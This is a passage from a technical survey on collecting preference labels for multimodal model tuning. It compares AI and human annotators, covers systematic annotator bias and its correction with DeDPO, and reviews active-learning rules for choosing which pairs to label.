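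AI annotators are attractive mainly because they cost less than people. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) paid the people who labelled its images $85 an hour, almost as much as Re-Align spent on its entire AI-built preference set.

### VLFeedback and RLAIF-V

Li, Xie and colleagues released VLFeedback, the first large AI-labelled preference set for vision-language models, in 2024. They collected about 82,000 instructions with images, took four answers to each from a pool of 12 models, and had GPT-4V rate every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. Tuning Qwen-VL-Chat on the resulting pairs with DPO produced relative gains of 6.9% in perception and 9.5% in cognition on MME, a broad test of vision-language models. This required no new human labels, but it relied on a much stronger model that few developers could inspect or run themselves.

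RLAIF-V, published in the same year by the group behind RLHF-V, used open models as annotators and made their job easier in two ways. Both answers in a pair came from the same model and prompt, so they differed less in style. A model also split each answer into separate claims, such as "the kayaker wears a helmet", and turned each claim into a yes/no question, so the annotator didn't have to judge a whole answer at once. The preferred answer was the one with fewer rejected claims. The published set has about 83,000 pairs, and the method reduced the rate of object hallucination in a 7-billion-parameter model by about 80% in relative terms. That is similar to RLHF-V's result with 1,400 human corrections, although the two projects started from different models.

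### How often AI annotators match people

In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that adding images lowers agreement. They sampled 100 pairs from each of eight tasks and had 10 annotators compare the two outputs in each pair. Agreement was 73% for text alone but between 59% and 63% for the seven tasks that involved images, audio or video. When the annotation also included written critiques and suggestions, agreement rose by 5 to 8 points on those seven tasks but by less than 1 point for text.

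Ji and colleagues present this as an analysis of agreement between humans and AI, but people and models such as GPT-4o had labelled the dataset together, and the published figures are described as human agreement. The study therefore doesn't cleanly compare AI with people, and the drop may reflect disagreement among people as much as mistakes by AI.

In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-4o did clearly worse than their own reward model on MM-RLHF's 170 test pairs. Their model was right on 85% of the pairs, and they considered GPT-4o's scores inadequate for use in training. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, published the same month, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) found that the best AI annotators, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right on 72% of 5,211 pairs of answers about images.

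Hu and colleagues' successor to that benchmark also covers generated images. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with people. For the last column, the preferred answer had to be correct and have sound reasoning, so those pairs test accuracy rather than taste.

| AI annotator | Generated images | Edited images | Text mixed with images | Reasoning about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
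| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open weights) | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |

Models improved quickly on the same test. GPT-4o did barely better than chance at reasoning about images, while Gemini 3 Pro was right four times in five. Gemini 3 Pro also beat reward models trained on human preferences for images, the best of which, HPSv3, scored 60.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these reward models judge newer images poorly because they learned from the output of older generators.

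Better annotators also picked better outputs. When GPT-5 chose the best of eight images from the generator FLUX, the score on a prompt-following test rose from 73% to 79%. Hu and colleagues did not test whether training on the better annotators' labels also improved models.

The same group reports human accuracy above 90%, but the figure is high largely because of how they selected the pairs. Three people judged each pair of generated outputs, and the group discarded pairs with divided or uncertain ratings, about half of the total. Annotators agreed with one another 95.6% of the time on the remaining pairs. Agreement between two annotators is far lower on ordinary pairs, at 65% in ImageReward and 78% in HPD v2.

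Hu and colleagues used another filter to remove most of the easy pairs, which made the test harder for AI. Before people saw the pairs of generated outputs, nine AI annotators judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers removed the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts were the same. The filter would also have removed any pair on which nearly all the models made the same mistake, because there were no human labels yet to check the verdicts against. The benchmark therefore can't show how common such mistakes are.

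A cheap AI annotator can do worse than chance at judging answers about images. Chen and colleagues list GPT-4o mini, which was used to build Re-Align's preference dataset, at 41.5% on VL-RewardBench and 34.5% on its pairs about hallucination. Guessing would score 50%. Skywork-VL-Reward, a trained reward model with 7 billion parameters, scored 73.0%. The benchmark over-represents pairs that small models get wrong, which helps explain why GPT-4o mini scored below chance.

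Recent studies report higher agreement on generated video. In *Loupe* (November 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same clip as the majority of five people in 87.7% of 300 randomly sampled pairs. Agreement was highest on visual correctness (90.0%) and lowest on aesthetics (80.3%). *VideoGen-Agent* (September 2026) reports 92.0% for the same model on 600 pairs. These figures aren't comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, who had removed the easy pairs. Both video papers also use Gemini to evaluate or train the systems they propose. Neither reports how often one person agrees with the majority of the others, which would put the results in context.

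Accuracy falls when the judgement depends on detail. *NextMotionQA* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Flash with people on generated human movement.

| What the annotator had to judge | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | 80% | 0.70 |
| A combination of actions | 56% | 0.35 |
| Movements of individual body parts | 40% | 0.10 |

The kappas imply chance agreement of about 33%, so the model did little better than guessing on body parts. For combined actions, its average scores still ranked the generators in the same order as people did, because errors on individual clips mostly cancelled out. Preference tuning depends on the labels for individual clips, so an annotator good enough to compare generators can still produce poor training labels.

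On the editing test in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83% at judging whether an edit followed the instruction, but 60% at judging whether the rest of the image stayed the same and 45% at judging visual quality.

### Errors that more AI labels don't remove

Hu and colleagues asked AI annotators to judge each pair several times and took the majority verdict. This removed few mistakes, because the models repeated nearly all of them each time they saw the pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 71.3% of the time with one verdict per pair and 72.5% with nine. If its mistakes had been random from one verdict to the next, nine verdicts should have raised its accuracy to more than 90%. The Qwen3-VL models did not improve at all.

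Hu and colleagues found that AI annotators favour reasoning that includes pictures. When people preferred the answer with a picture, GPT-5 agreed 88.2% of the time, but when people preferred the text-only answer, it agreed only 38.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap of 17.9 points. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes a bias towards the more informative answer. In the kayaker example, this bias would favour the answer with the invented helmet, because it mentions more.

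AI annotators may also pay little attention to the quality they are supposed to judge. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) took comparison figures from computer-vision papers and asked 21 models which result was best on a named criterion, such as sharpness or the completeness of a surface. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the result favoured by each paper's authors 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% by chance. Those authors normally favoured their own method, but two independent raters who saw only the images agreed with them about as often as Gemini did (62.5% and 68.2% of the time, on a smaller set of questions).

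Vu and colleagues then removed the criterion and asked only which output was better overall. The six models they tested this way kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. If annotators treat a question about physics much like a question about overall quality, separate scores such as those in ReWorld are less independent than they appear. The order of the options also affected the answers, and Gemini chose the same image in every order on only 64.7% of questions.

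Different AI annotators can miss the same errors. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two ways of getting a correct image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One took a single image from a version tuned with reinforcement learning. The other generated 16 images with the original version and used a vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, to pick one. People judged the tuned version's images correct more often, by 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. A second vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, found no difference in the first check because it accepted many of the incorrect images that InternVL3.5-8B had picked. An older kind of judge, based on object detection, overstated the gap as almost twice what people found.

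The two vision-language models come from different families but have related language components. Choosing the best of 16 also makes shared mistakes more visible, because the picker selects whatever it judges to be right. Preference tuning similarly moves a generator towards whatever its annotator rewards.

Suppose that every pair contains a vivid image and a muted one, and that people prefer the vivid image in 40% of pairs. An AI annotator agrees with people whenever they prefer the vivid image, but when they prefer the muted one, it picks the vivid one a third of the time. It agrees with people in 80% of pairs, but it picks the vivid image in 60% of them, compared with 40% for people.

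| Number of AI labels | Likely estimate of how often the vivid image wins | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 59% to 61% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.9% to 60.1% | 40% |

Collecting more labels with the same bias only makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer. A second annotator with that bias would not correct the error, and neither would a loss designed for randomly flipped labels. The same is true of biases that human annotators share.

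### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a small set of human labels to estimate how the AI annotator errs. They took 5,000 image pairs that FiFA had selected from Pick-a-Pic, kept the human labels for a random 1,250, and treated the other 3,750 as unlabelled. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then supplied labels. On a separate sample, its labels agreed with people's for about 80% of pairs.

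The loss has two parts:

DeDPO loss = average over all pairs of L(AI label) + average over human-labelled pairs of [L(human label) − L(AI label)]

where L is the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss under a given label. The first part trains on the AI labels as if they were correct. The second part measures, on pairs where both labels are known, how much the loss would change if the human label replaced the AI one. Because the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the two AI terms have the same expected value and cancel, leaving the loss that human labels would have given. This holds however biased the AI annotator is.

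The same calculation can be written as a new target label for each pair. Let 1 mean that the first image won and 0 that the second did. Unlabelled pairs keep the AI label. For a human-labelled pair, the target is

AI label + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

With 5,000 pairs and 1,250 human labels, the multiplier is 4. If the two labels agree, the target stays equal to the AI's label. If the AI chose the second image and the person chose the first, the target becomes 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, and in the opposite case it becomes 1 − 4 = −3. Each error on a human-labelled pair also represents about three similar errors on pairs that nobody checked.

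In the example with vivid images, the AI annotator picks the vivid image in about 60% of the human-labelled pairs and people pick it in 40%. Subtracting the 20-point difference from the AI's overall share gives the correct 40%. The correction has its own sampling error, so the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 1,670 human labels. The 3,750 AI labels therefore add about as much precision as 420 human labels would. Even with unlimited AI labels, the estimate would only be as precise as one from 1,875 human labels. This calculation covers a single average, whereas a generator learns many patterns at once, but it shows why removing bias doesn't make an AI label as informative as a human one.

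#### What the AI annotator got wrong

Pham and colleagues examined prompts on which Qwen and people disagreed. Qwen tended to choose images that followed the requested artistic style and formed a coherent scene, but it didn't connect terms such as "8k" or "hyper-detailed" with realistic texture. People often chose the more photorealistic image, even when the prompt asked for a painting or the image left out a requested detail. They give four example prompts but don't count how many disagreements fit this pattern.

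Where Qwen and people disagree, Qwen is wrong if the aim is to predict users' choices. But if the generator is meant to follow the prompt, people are arguably wrong in some of these cases, and DeDPO would train the generator to repeat their errors.

#### Results with a quarter of the human labels

The table shows PickScores for two generators.

| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
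| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, ordinary DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |

DeDPO matched training on all 5,000 human labels, but simply mixing in the AI labels did not. On SD1.5, ordinary DPO did slightly worse with the AI labels than without them. DeDPO was also more stable when Pham and colleagues kept about 1,250 human labels and raised the number of AI labels to about 98,000. Its PickScore stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, while ordinary DPO's peaked at 21.82 and then fell to 21.69.

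The saving in human work is smaller than it looks, because FiFA's selection of the 5,000 pairs depended on the human choices used to train PickScore. PickScore also measured the results. On a second dataset, HPD v2, matching full human labelling is not a demanding test, because using all 5,000 human labels instead of 1,250 made no difference to SD1.5's PickScore and raised SDXL's by only 0.05.

The older image-text model CLIP agreed with people on only about 50% of pairs, no better than chance. As expected, DeDPO with CLIP's labels did no better on SDXL than the 1,250 human labels alone. But on SD1.5 it scored 21.90, almost the same as with Qwen's much better labels. Labels that match people only at chance can't teach the model what people prefer, so part of the gain on SD1.5 must come from something else, perhaps the extra weight on human-labelled pairs.

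No people judged the tuned models. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose DeDPO's images in about 57% of comparisons and those of the model trained entirely on human labels in about 30%, with the rest tied. Gemini may, like Qwen, rate coherent scenes and faithful style highly, which would favour DeDPO's model because it was trained mostly on Qwen's labels.

#### Methods built for random noise

Pham and colleagues also tested three losses meant for unreliable labels, first on Qwen's labels and then on human labels with a random 20% reversed to match Qwen's error rate. The losses were label smoothing, IPO, which stops the margin from growing without limit, and a distributionally robust loss, which optimizes for the worst plausible mixture of the data. The figures are PickScores on SD1.5.

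| Method | Qwen's labels | 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 21.71 | 21.49 |
| Label smoothing | 21.64 | 21.62 |
| IPO | 21.52 | 21.51 |
| Distributionally robust loss | 21.63 | 21.66 |
| DeDPO | 21.91 | 21.72 |

All three methods performed better than ordinary DPO when the errors were random, but worse when the errors were Qwen's. They discount every label to some extent, which limits the damage from scattered mistakes but doesn't reveal the direction of a systematic one. Only labels from a source other than the annotator can reveal that direction, and the three methods cannot treat the human labels as more reliable than the rest.

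Qwen's errors also hurt ordinary DPO less than the same number of random errors did. This may be because Qwen errs mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label matters less, or because PickScore shares some of Qwen's preferences.

DeDPO requires an AI annotator that has not learned from the human-labelled pairs. If the annotator had memorised them, it would make no errors on them, and the correction would be zero however many errors it made on other pairs. Pham and colleagues therefore prefer a ready-made vision-language model to one that labels its own training data. The human-labelled pairs must also be representative of the whole pool, or the developer has to adjust the weights.

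### When to use people and when to use AI

The arguments for using human annotators are that people judge fine visual detail better than models do and that models share mistakes. Zhang and colleagues chose human annotators for MM-RLHF because good answers often differ only slightly, and because people are better at noticing that a question is ambiguous or can't be answered. GPT-4o's weak results in early 2025 supported that choice. Newer models are much better, but they are still less reliable on close comparisons. In tests by Hu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of image pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. Preference tuning often uses same-generator pairs, because on-policy data comes from a single model.

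Human judgment is also the only available reference for taste. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) had four AI models compare critiques of images written by people with critiques written by AI. GPT-4o preferred the AI critique in 88.7% of pairs and Claude Opus 5 in 51.3%, so a developer's conclusion would depend on which model they used as the annotator. All four preferred critiques by the two strongest models to those by people. Without human judges, we can't tell whether those critiques were better or whether AI models are biased toward AI writing.

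AI annotators are cheap enough to label every pair, don't get tired, and can apply a new rubric to the whole dataset overnight. Their accuracy is improving, while human agreement is not, and they may already match a single hired annotator on easy comparisons. Their consistency is useful mainly for questions with checkable answers. On questions of taste, it means one model's preferences shape the entire dataset.

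Some methods combine AI and human annotators. DeDPO, tested on images, replaced three quarters of the human labels in its final training set. Hu and colleagues used nine AI annotators to screen out easy pairs of generated images before paying people to label the rest, but they don't report how many pairs this saved. The largest measured saving was on text, with RLTHF, a 2025 method from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues. A language model labels everything, and people check the pairs that a reward model suggests are mislabelled. This matched full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human work. None of these studies measured savings on video, where human viewing time is most expensive.

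Routing by confidence, in which people label only the pairs an AI annotator is unsure about, leaves the annotator's confident mistakes in place. Suppose an AI annotator is confident about 70 of 100 pairs and right on 63 of them, and unsure about the other 30 and right on 17. If people who are right 85% of the time label the 30 unsure pairs instead, the number of correct labels rises from 80 to between 88 and 89. The seven confident mistakes remain, including those caused by a shared preference for vivid images. Swapping the order of the two images, an easy way to find pairs the annotator is unsure about, wouldn't expose those mistakes either.

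A developer can look for errors among the pairs the AI annotator labelled confidently by also sending people a random sample of those pairs. If 100 of them contain ten errors and nine of those favour the more vivid image, the annotator has a bias that its confidence scores would not have revealed. To apply DeDPO's correction to the combined labels, the developer has to weight each human label by the inverse of its chance of selection. If people check every pair the annotator is unsure about but only one confident pair in 20, each error they find among the confident pairs must count 20 times. A few careless human labels in that small sample could therefore distort the correction considerably, so it makes most sense to pay for several votes on those pairs.

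## Experiments on choosing which comparisons people should label

A developer who wants human labels has to decide which pairs are worth paying for. In active learning, an algorithm makes that decision in rounds. A selection rule scores every pair in an unlabelled pool, usually using the current model, and people label the highest-scoring batch. The developer then retrains the model on all the labels collected so far and uses it to score the remaining pairs. This repeats until the budget runs out. FiFA, by contrast, filters pairs that people have already labelled, so it reduces training time but not the number of labels people have to provide.

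Active learning is worthwhile only if the final model is better than one trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Nearly all experiments that make this comparison use text, and AI models supply the labels.

### Selection rules on a small pool

Suppose the pool contains six pairs of images and the developer can afford three labels.

| Pair | First image and second image | Model's predicted preference for the first | People who prefer the first |
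|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cup in the right place; cleaner rendering | 52% | 60% |
| B | The same two images as A, slightly cropped | 51% | 60% |
| C | Photograph of a cat; drawing of a cat | 50% | 50% |
| D | Hand with five fingers; hand with six | 55% | 95% |
| E | Sharp portrait; noise | 99% | 99% |
| F | Vivid landscape; muted landscape | 90% | 30% |

An uncertainty rule picks C, B and A, the pairs with predictions closest to 50%. The labels for A and B then answer the same question, and the label for C records one person's taste. The rule misses D, where a single label would probably have taught the model a preference that almost everyone shares. It doesn't distinguish pairs on which people disagree, such as C, from pairs the model hasn't learned to judge, such as D.

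A diversity rule spreads the labels over pairs that look different from one another, without using the predictions. It might pick A, E and F, which covers more subjects but wastes a label on E. A combined rule could discard near-duplicates and then take the most uncertain remaining pairs, which gives C, B and D. It still uses a label on C, because only repeated labels would show that people disagree about that pair.

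The near-duplicate problem also occurs in real data. Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Multimodal Active Learning*, plotted the images that an uncertainty rule selected from a set of captioned pictures. These images clustered in one narrow region, while those a combined rule selected were more spread out.

Diversity can help even without a measure of uncertainty. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, generated up to 128 answers to each text prompt and chose two to label. Their rule maximises

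typicality + λ × diversity

where typicality is the chosen answers' average similarity to the other answers, which serves as a stand-in for quality, and diversity is higher when the two chosen answers are less alike. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on labels from a reward model, and a different reward model judged the results. With λ at 0.5 or 1, the tuned model beat the starting model in 60.3% of comparisons, against 57.1% to 57.9% for random pairs. With λ at 0, it won only 55.3%, so picking two typical answers was worse than picking at random. A second judge put the best setting only about one point ahead of the best random result.

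### Active Preference Learning

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed an early selection method for DPO. It first looks for prompts on which the language model's answers are unpredictable. For each prompt x, the model writes N answers, and the method estimates the entropy as

H(x) ≈ −(1/N) × [log π(y₁|x) + … + log π(y_N|x)]

It keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, generates two answers to each, and selects the pairs with the largest implicit margin:

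|r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|

Here r̂ is DPO's implicit score for an answer, the log-ratio from the first section. Ranking the pool above by margin alone would pick E, F and D, which are at the opposite end of the list from the pairs an uncertainty rule would pick. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find pairs like F, where the model is confidently wrong, because DPO learns most from these.

The argument depends on how often the model is wrong. When the model gives one answer a 90% chance of being preferred, a label's push on the margin is 0.1 if it agrees with the model and 0.9 if it doesn't. At 50%, the push is 0.5 either way. By this measure, labeling a pair the model is confident about is more useful than labeling an uncertain one only if the label contradicts the model more than half the time. However, answers with a large margin may also differ more from each other, and then the same push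 changes the model more.

Muldrew and colleagues tested the method on two text tasks, completing film reviews positively and summarising Reddit posts, with models of about 800 million parameters. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. They chose it over GPT-3.5 because, when given the same pair twice, GPT-4 repeated its verdict more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 60%. After each round of 128 new labels, they trained the original model again on all the labels collected so far. The table gives average win rates over nine runs, against the starting model for reviews and against human summaries for Reddit posts.

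| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

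The rules did about equally well in the first round, when every implicit margin is still zero and the margin rule has nothing to rank. In later rounds, choosing by margin helped and entropy added little. On film reviews, choosing by entropy and margin gave slightly better results than random choice with a third fewer labels (512 rather than 768). The margin rule's lead over random choice on this task shrank from six points at 256 labels to two at 768. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone because it is simpler.

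The margin rule also selected many pairs on which, according to GPT-4, the model was confidently wrong. With human annotators, some of these apparent mistakes would be labeling errors. Suppose the rule selects 100 pairs, the model is right about 90 of them, and annotators reverse 20% of labels at random. The annotators would correct 8 of the model's 10 mistakes but contradict it on 18 pairs where it was right. These 26 disagreements would produce the strongest training updates, and more than two thirds of those updates would be in the wrong direction.

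### ActiveDPO

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, measure uncertainty through the model's gradients. The gradient of an answer's score shows how the score would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. If d is the difference between the gradients of the two answers' scores, the rule picks the pair with the largest

√(dᵀ V⁻¹ d)

where V adds up d dᵀ over all the pairs chosen so far. This is the same kind of formula as the one for G-optimal design in the section on theory, with gradients of the model being tuned in place of fixed features.

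V also makes the rule less likely to choose duplicates. Suppose V starts as the identity matrix and two pairs have the same d, with length 1, so each has a squared score of 1. After the rule chooses one, the other's squared score falls to 0.5, while a pair with an unrelated gradient keeps its full score. Lin and colleagues update V after every choice, so the rule avoids duplicates within a batch as well as across rounds.

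A large model's gradient is too big to store for thousands of pairs. The method therefore computes gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compresses each gradient at random to 8,192 numbers. It also rescales all gradients to the same magnitude so that an answer's length doesn't affect its chance of selection. The paper is inconsistent about which answers would otherwise benefit, naming short ones in one passage and long ones in another. Rescaling helped on one of the two datasets and made little difference on the other.

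The tests used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. In each round, the rule chose 50 pairs from 3,000. A reward model trained on human choices labelled these pairs and later scored the tuned model's answers to 100 prompts. ActiveDPO generally earned the highest average reward, but in at least one case its lead was gone by the last round. Lin and colleagues expect selection rules to perform more alike on larger models and on very noisy data. Their theorem covers very wide, fully connected networks, and there is still no full proof for the transformers used in practice.

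In the same tests, Active Preference Learning did well on Gemma but worse than random choice on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that large margins reveal mistakes early on but later belong mostly to pairs the model already orders correctly. In the pool of six, the rule would run out of pairs like F and be left with pairs like E.

Researchers found that the best preference data depends on the model. They trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different texts and then tuned both on each of three preference sets. The set that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. Labelled pairs chosen for one model may therefore be less useful for its successor, whereas a random sample doesn't favour any model.

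### Random choice as a competitor

The strongest evidence against active selection comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They tested entropy followed by margin, the combined rule from Active Preference Learning, on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, using four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The current model wrote all the candidate answers. Random and active selection had the same labelling budget.

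The labels came from three reward models of different strengths and from three versions of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured how often the tuned model beat the starting model according to the judge, and how tuning changed average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, mostly averages over three runs.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
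|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
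| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, and active selection in the other 10. Random choice won all six combinations judged by a GPT-5 model, by 3 to 19 points. With GPT-5 itself as judge, the model tuned on selected pairs was no better than the starting model. On harmlessness with GPT-5-mini, random choice had higher win rates, but selection had slightly higher benchmark accuracy for all three models.

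A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took about 20 times as long as with random choice (181 seconds versus 9). The extra time went to generating candidates and computing their entropies and margins.

#### When selection prevented a collapse

Oh and colleagues highlight one exception, Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With random pairs, its average accuracy fell by about 10 points under one judge and 12 under another, but it barely changed with selected pairs. The spread between runs suggests that, under each judge, one run in three lost roughly 30 points while the others lost much less.

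A judge's scores may not reveal such a collapse. In one example, Gemma-2B's answers averaged 206 characters before training, and after 500 steps all 16 sampled answers were empty. The Beaver reward model still scored the tuned model's answers higher than the starting model's more than 70% of the time.

Oh and colleagues conclude that selection may make training more stable in fragile settings. They say this benefit fades with stronger models, but under the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B also lost nearly 12 points with random pairs and less than 1 with selected ones. The pattern didn't hold for instruction following, where accuracy fell by more than 9 points in three combinations with random pairs and in three with selected ones. Across all tasks, accuracy fell this much in six combinations with random pairs and three with selected ones. If each fall reflects one bad run among about 80, the difference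 could easily be due to chance.

#### How far the result extends

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, that their prompts came from two public sources, and that the results varied with the judge. They suggest that random choice did well because modern models already do most of what preference tuning trains them to do, and because any sample of a model's own answers provides a useful training signal.

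The number of labelled pairs may also matter. Their training settings imply about 10,000 per run, while Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 and saw the advantage of selection shrink on one of two tasks as the number grew. The results are therefore compatible if selection helps mainly when labels are very scarce. They are strong evidence against using this particular rule by default, but provide little evidence about rules like ActiveDPO's, which penalise duplicates.

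### Choosing pairs with a large quality gap

A larger, more varied pool of answers may give a selection rule more to choose from. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open language models answer each prompt. A group of small networks predicted each answer's score, and the spread of their predictions measured the uncertainty. The selection rule then chose two answers for an AI judge to compare.

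One of their rules, DeltaUCB, picks the two answers with the largest plausible gap in score. Suppose answer A has a predicted score of 2 ± 0.5, B has 1 ± 2, and C has −1 ± 0.5. B could score as high as 3 and C as low as −1.5, so the rule compares B with C. A rule based only on uncertainty would compare A with B, because it is least certain which of those two is better. A second rule, DRTS, draws two sets of random scores from the predictions. It pairs the highest-scoring answer in one set with the lowest-scoring answer in the other, which adds some variety.

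These rules needed as little as one sixth of the annotated data to match or beat fixed methods of choosing pairs. That is a much larger reduction than in the earlier studies, although it also comes from text with AI labels. Zhao and Jun recommend labeling near-ties, but they aim to order every pair correctly, whereas Melikidze and colleagues also tested how well the tuned models performed.

The pool of answers may explain much of the disagreement with Oh and colleagues. Answers from 30 models of very different sizes vary greatly in quality, so a random pair often has a smaller quality gap than a chosen pair could. A single model's answers to one prompt tend to be more alike, which gives a selection rule less variation to work with. Melikidze and colleagues also tried pairing answers from a small and a large Qwen model and assuming that the large model's answer was better. This needed no labels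 and worked for DPO, but not for training reward models. For DPO, some of the benefit of large gaps may therefore come from the contrast between the answers, with the label adding little.

#### Saving computation with DOTA

Another method, DOTA, aims to save computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, object that most selection methods generate answers to every prompt and then discard most of them. DOTA groups similar prompts into clusters, generates and labels answers for a few prompts from each, and computes the preference perplexity of each pair:

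PFP = log π(l|x) − log π(w|x)

where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. A high value means that the model is more likely to write the rejected answer. DOTA then favours clusters with a high average, plus a bonus for those it has rarely sampled, so it doesn't keep returning to the same kind of prompt.

On models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, DOTA matched the results of training on the full pool with a third of the computation. The argument for its formula has a gap, because the size of a DPO update depends on how quickly the difference in log-probabilities changes with the model's parameters, not on how large the difference is. The formula also treats wrong labels as valuable. If the model gives the better answer a log-probability 2 higher than the worse one, a correct label gives a PFP of −2 and a reversed label gives +2. Reward models supplied the labels in these experiments,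 so the results don't show how well DOTA would work when people label carelessly.

### What the text results leave open

The formulas are easy to apply to vision-language models, since the prompt x can include an image, but harder to apply to image and video generators. A developer could use denoising errors in place of probabilities, as Diffusion-DPO does, but a single estimate varies with the random noise. Ranking thousands of pairs reliably would probably require several estimates for each image and even more for each video.

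Random choice also may not do as well on images and video. A language model may already produce plenty of informative answers, but some visual faults are important and rare. If 1% of the pairs in a pool show a glass that doesn't fill when someone pours water into it, 1,000 random pairs will include only about ten examples. A good selection rule could find more if the model's scores reflect the fault.

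The extra 172 seconds per cycle that Oh and colleagues measured for selection are hard to justify when a reward model labels pairs almost for free, but easier to justify when people do the labeling. In CapArena, a person needed 142 seconds to compare two image descriptions, which would cost about €0.59 at €15 an hour. That would cover the extra computing time if an hour on the GPU costs less than about €12. Selection could therefore recover its cost by saving one human comparison per cycle, but the combined rule from Active Preference Learning mostly didn't save any.

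Annotators also have to wait while the model retrains. At CapArena's pace, one person takes about two hours to label a batch of 50 pairs, the size used in ActiveDPO. A team of 50, like MM-RLHF's, would finish the same batch in a few minutes. Larger batches would keep the team busy, but the model would update its scores less often.

The simulated annotators are probably also too reliable. A reward model normally labels a pair the same way every time, so a selection rule never has to request a second label and gets no evidence that people disagree. With real annotators, contested pairs such as the photograph and the drawing could use up much of the budget.

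### Active learning with images and text

Two recent studies test active learning on more than one kind of input, but neither collects preferences. Zhang and Zhu studied how to match images with captions. Their algorithm starts with unmatched images and captions, and each unit of budget reveals the correct partner of one item. In each round it:

- chooses whichever side, images or captions, the existing matches cover less well
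- picks a varied shortlist from that side
- selects the items on the shortlist whose two most likely partners have the closest scores

ColorSwap is a set of 1,400 image-caption pairs that tests whether a model connects colours with the right objects. On this set, the algorithm needed 15% of the matches to do as well as random choice did with 25%, a reduction of 40%, or about 140 matches. It needed a third fewer matches than an uncertainty rule. On MS-COCO, a much larger set of captioned photographs, the reduction was 20%, or about 5,900 matches.

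These savings may not carry over to preferences. Each image has a correct caption, so uncertainty usually means that the model has something to learn. In ColorSwap, the gap between the model's top two candidate matches was about four times as large for items it matched correctly as for those it got wrong. With preferences, however, a small gap between two images' reward scores may just mean that people like both. The datasets also already contained the correct matches, so the study did not test human annotators. Zhang and Zhu say that their method would need substantial changes to work with generative models.

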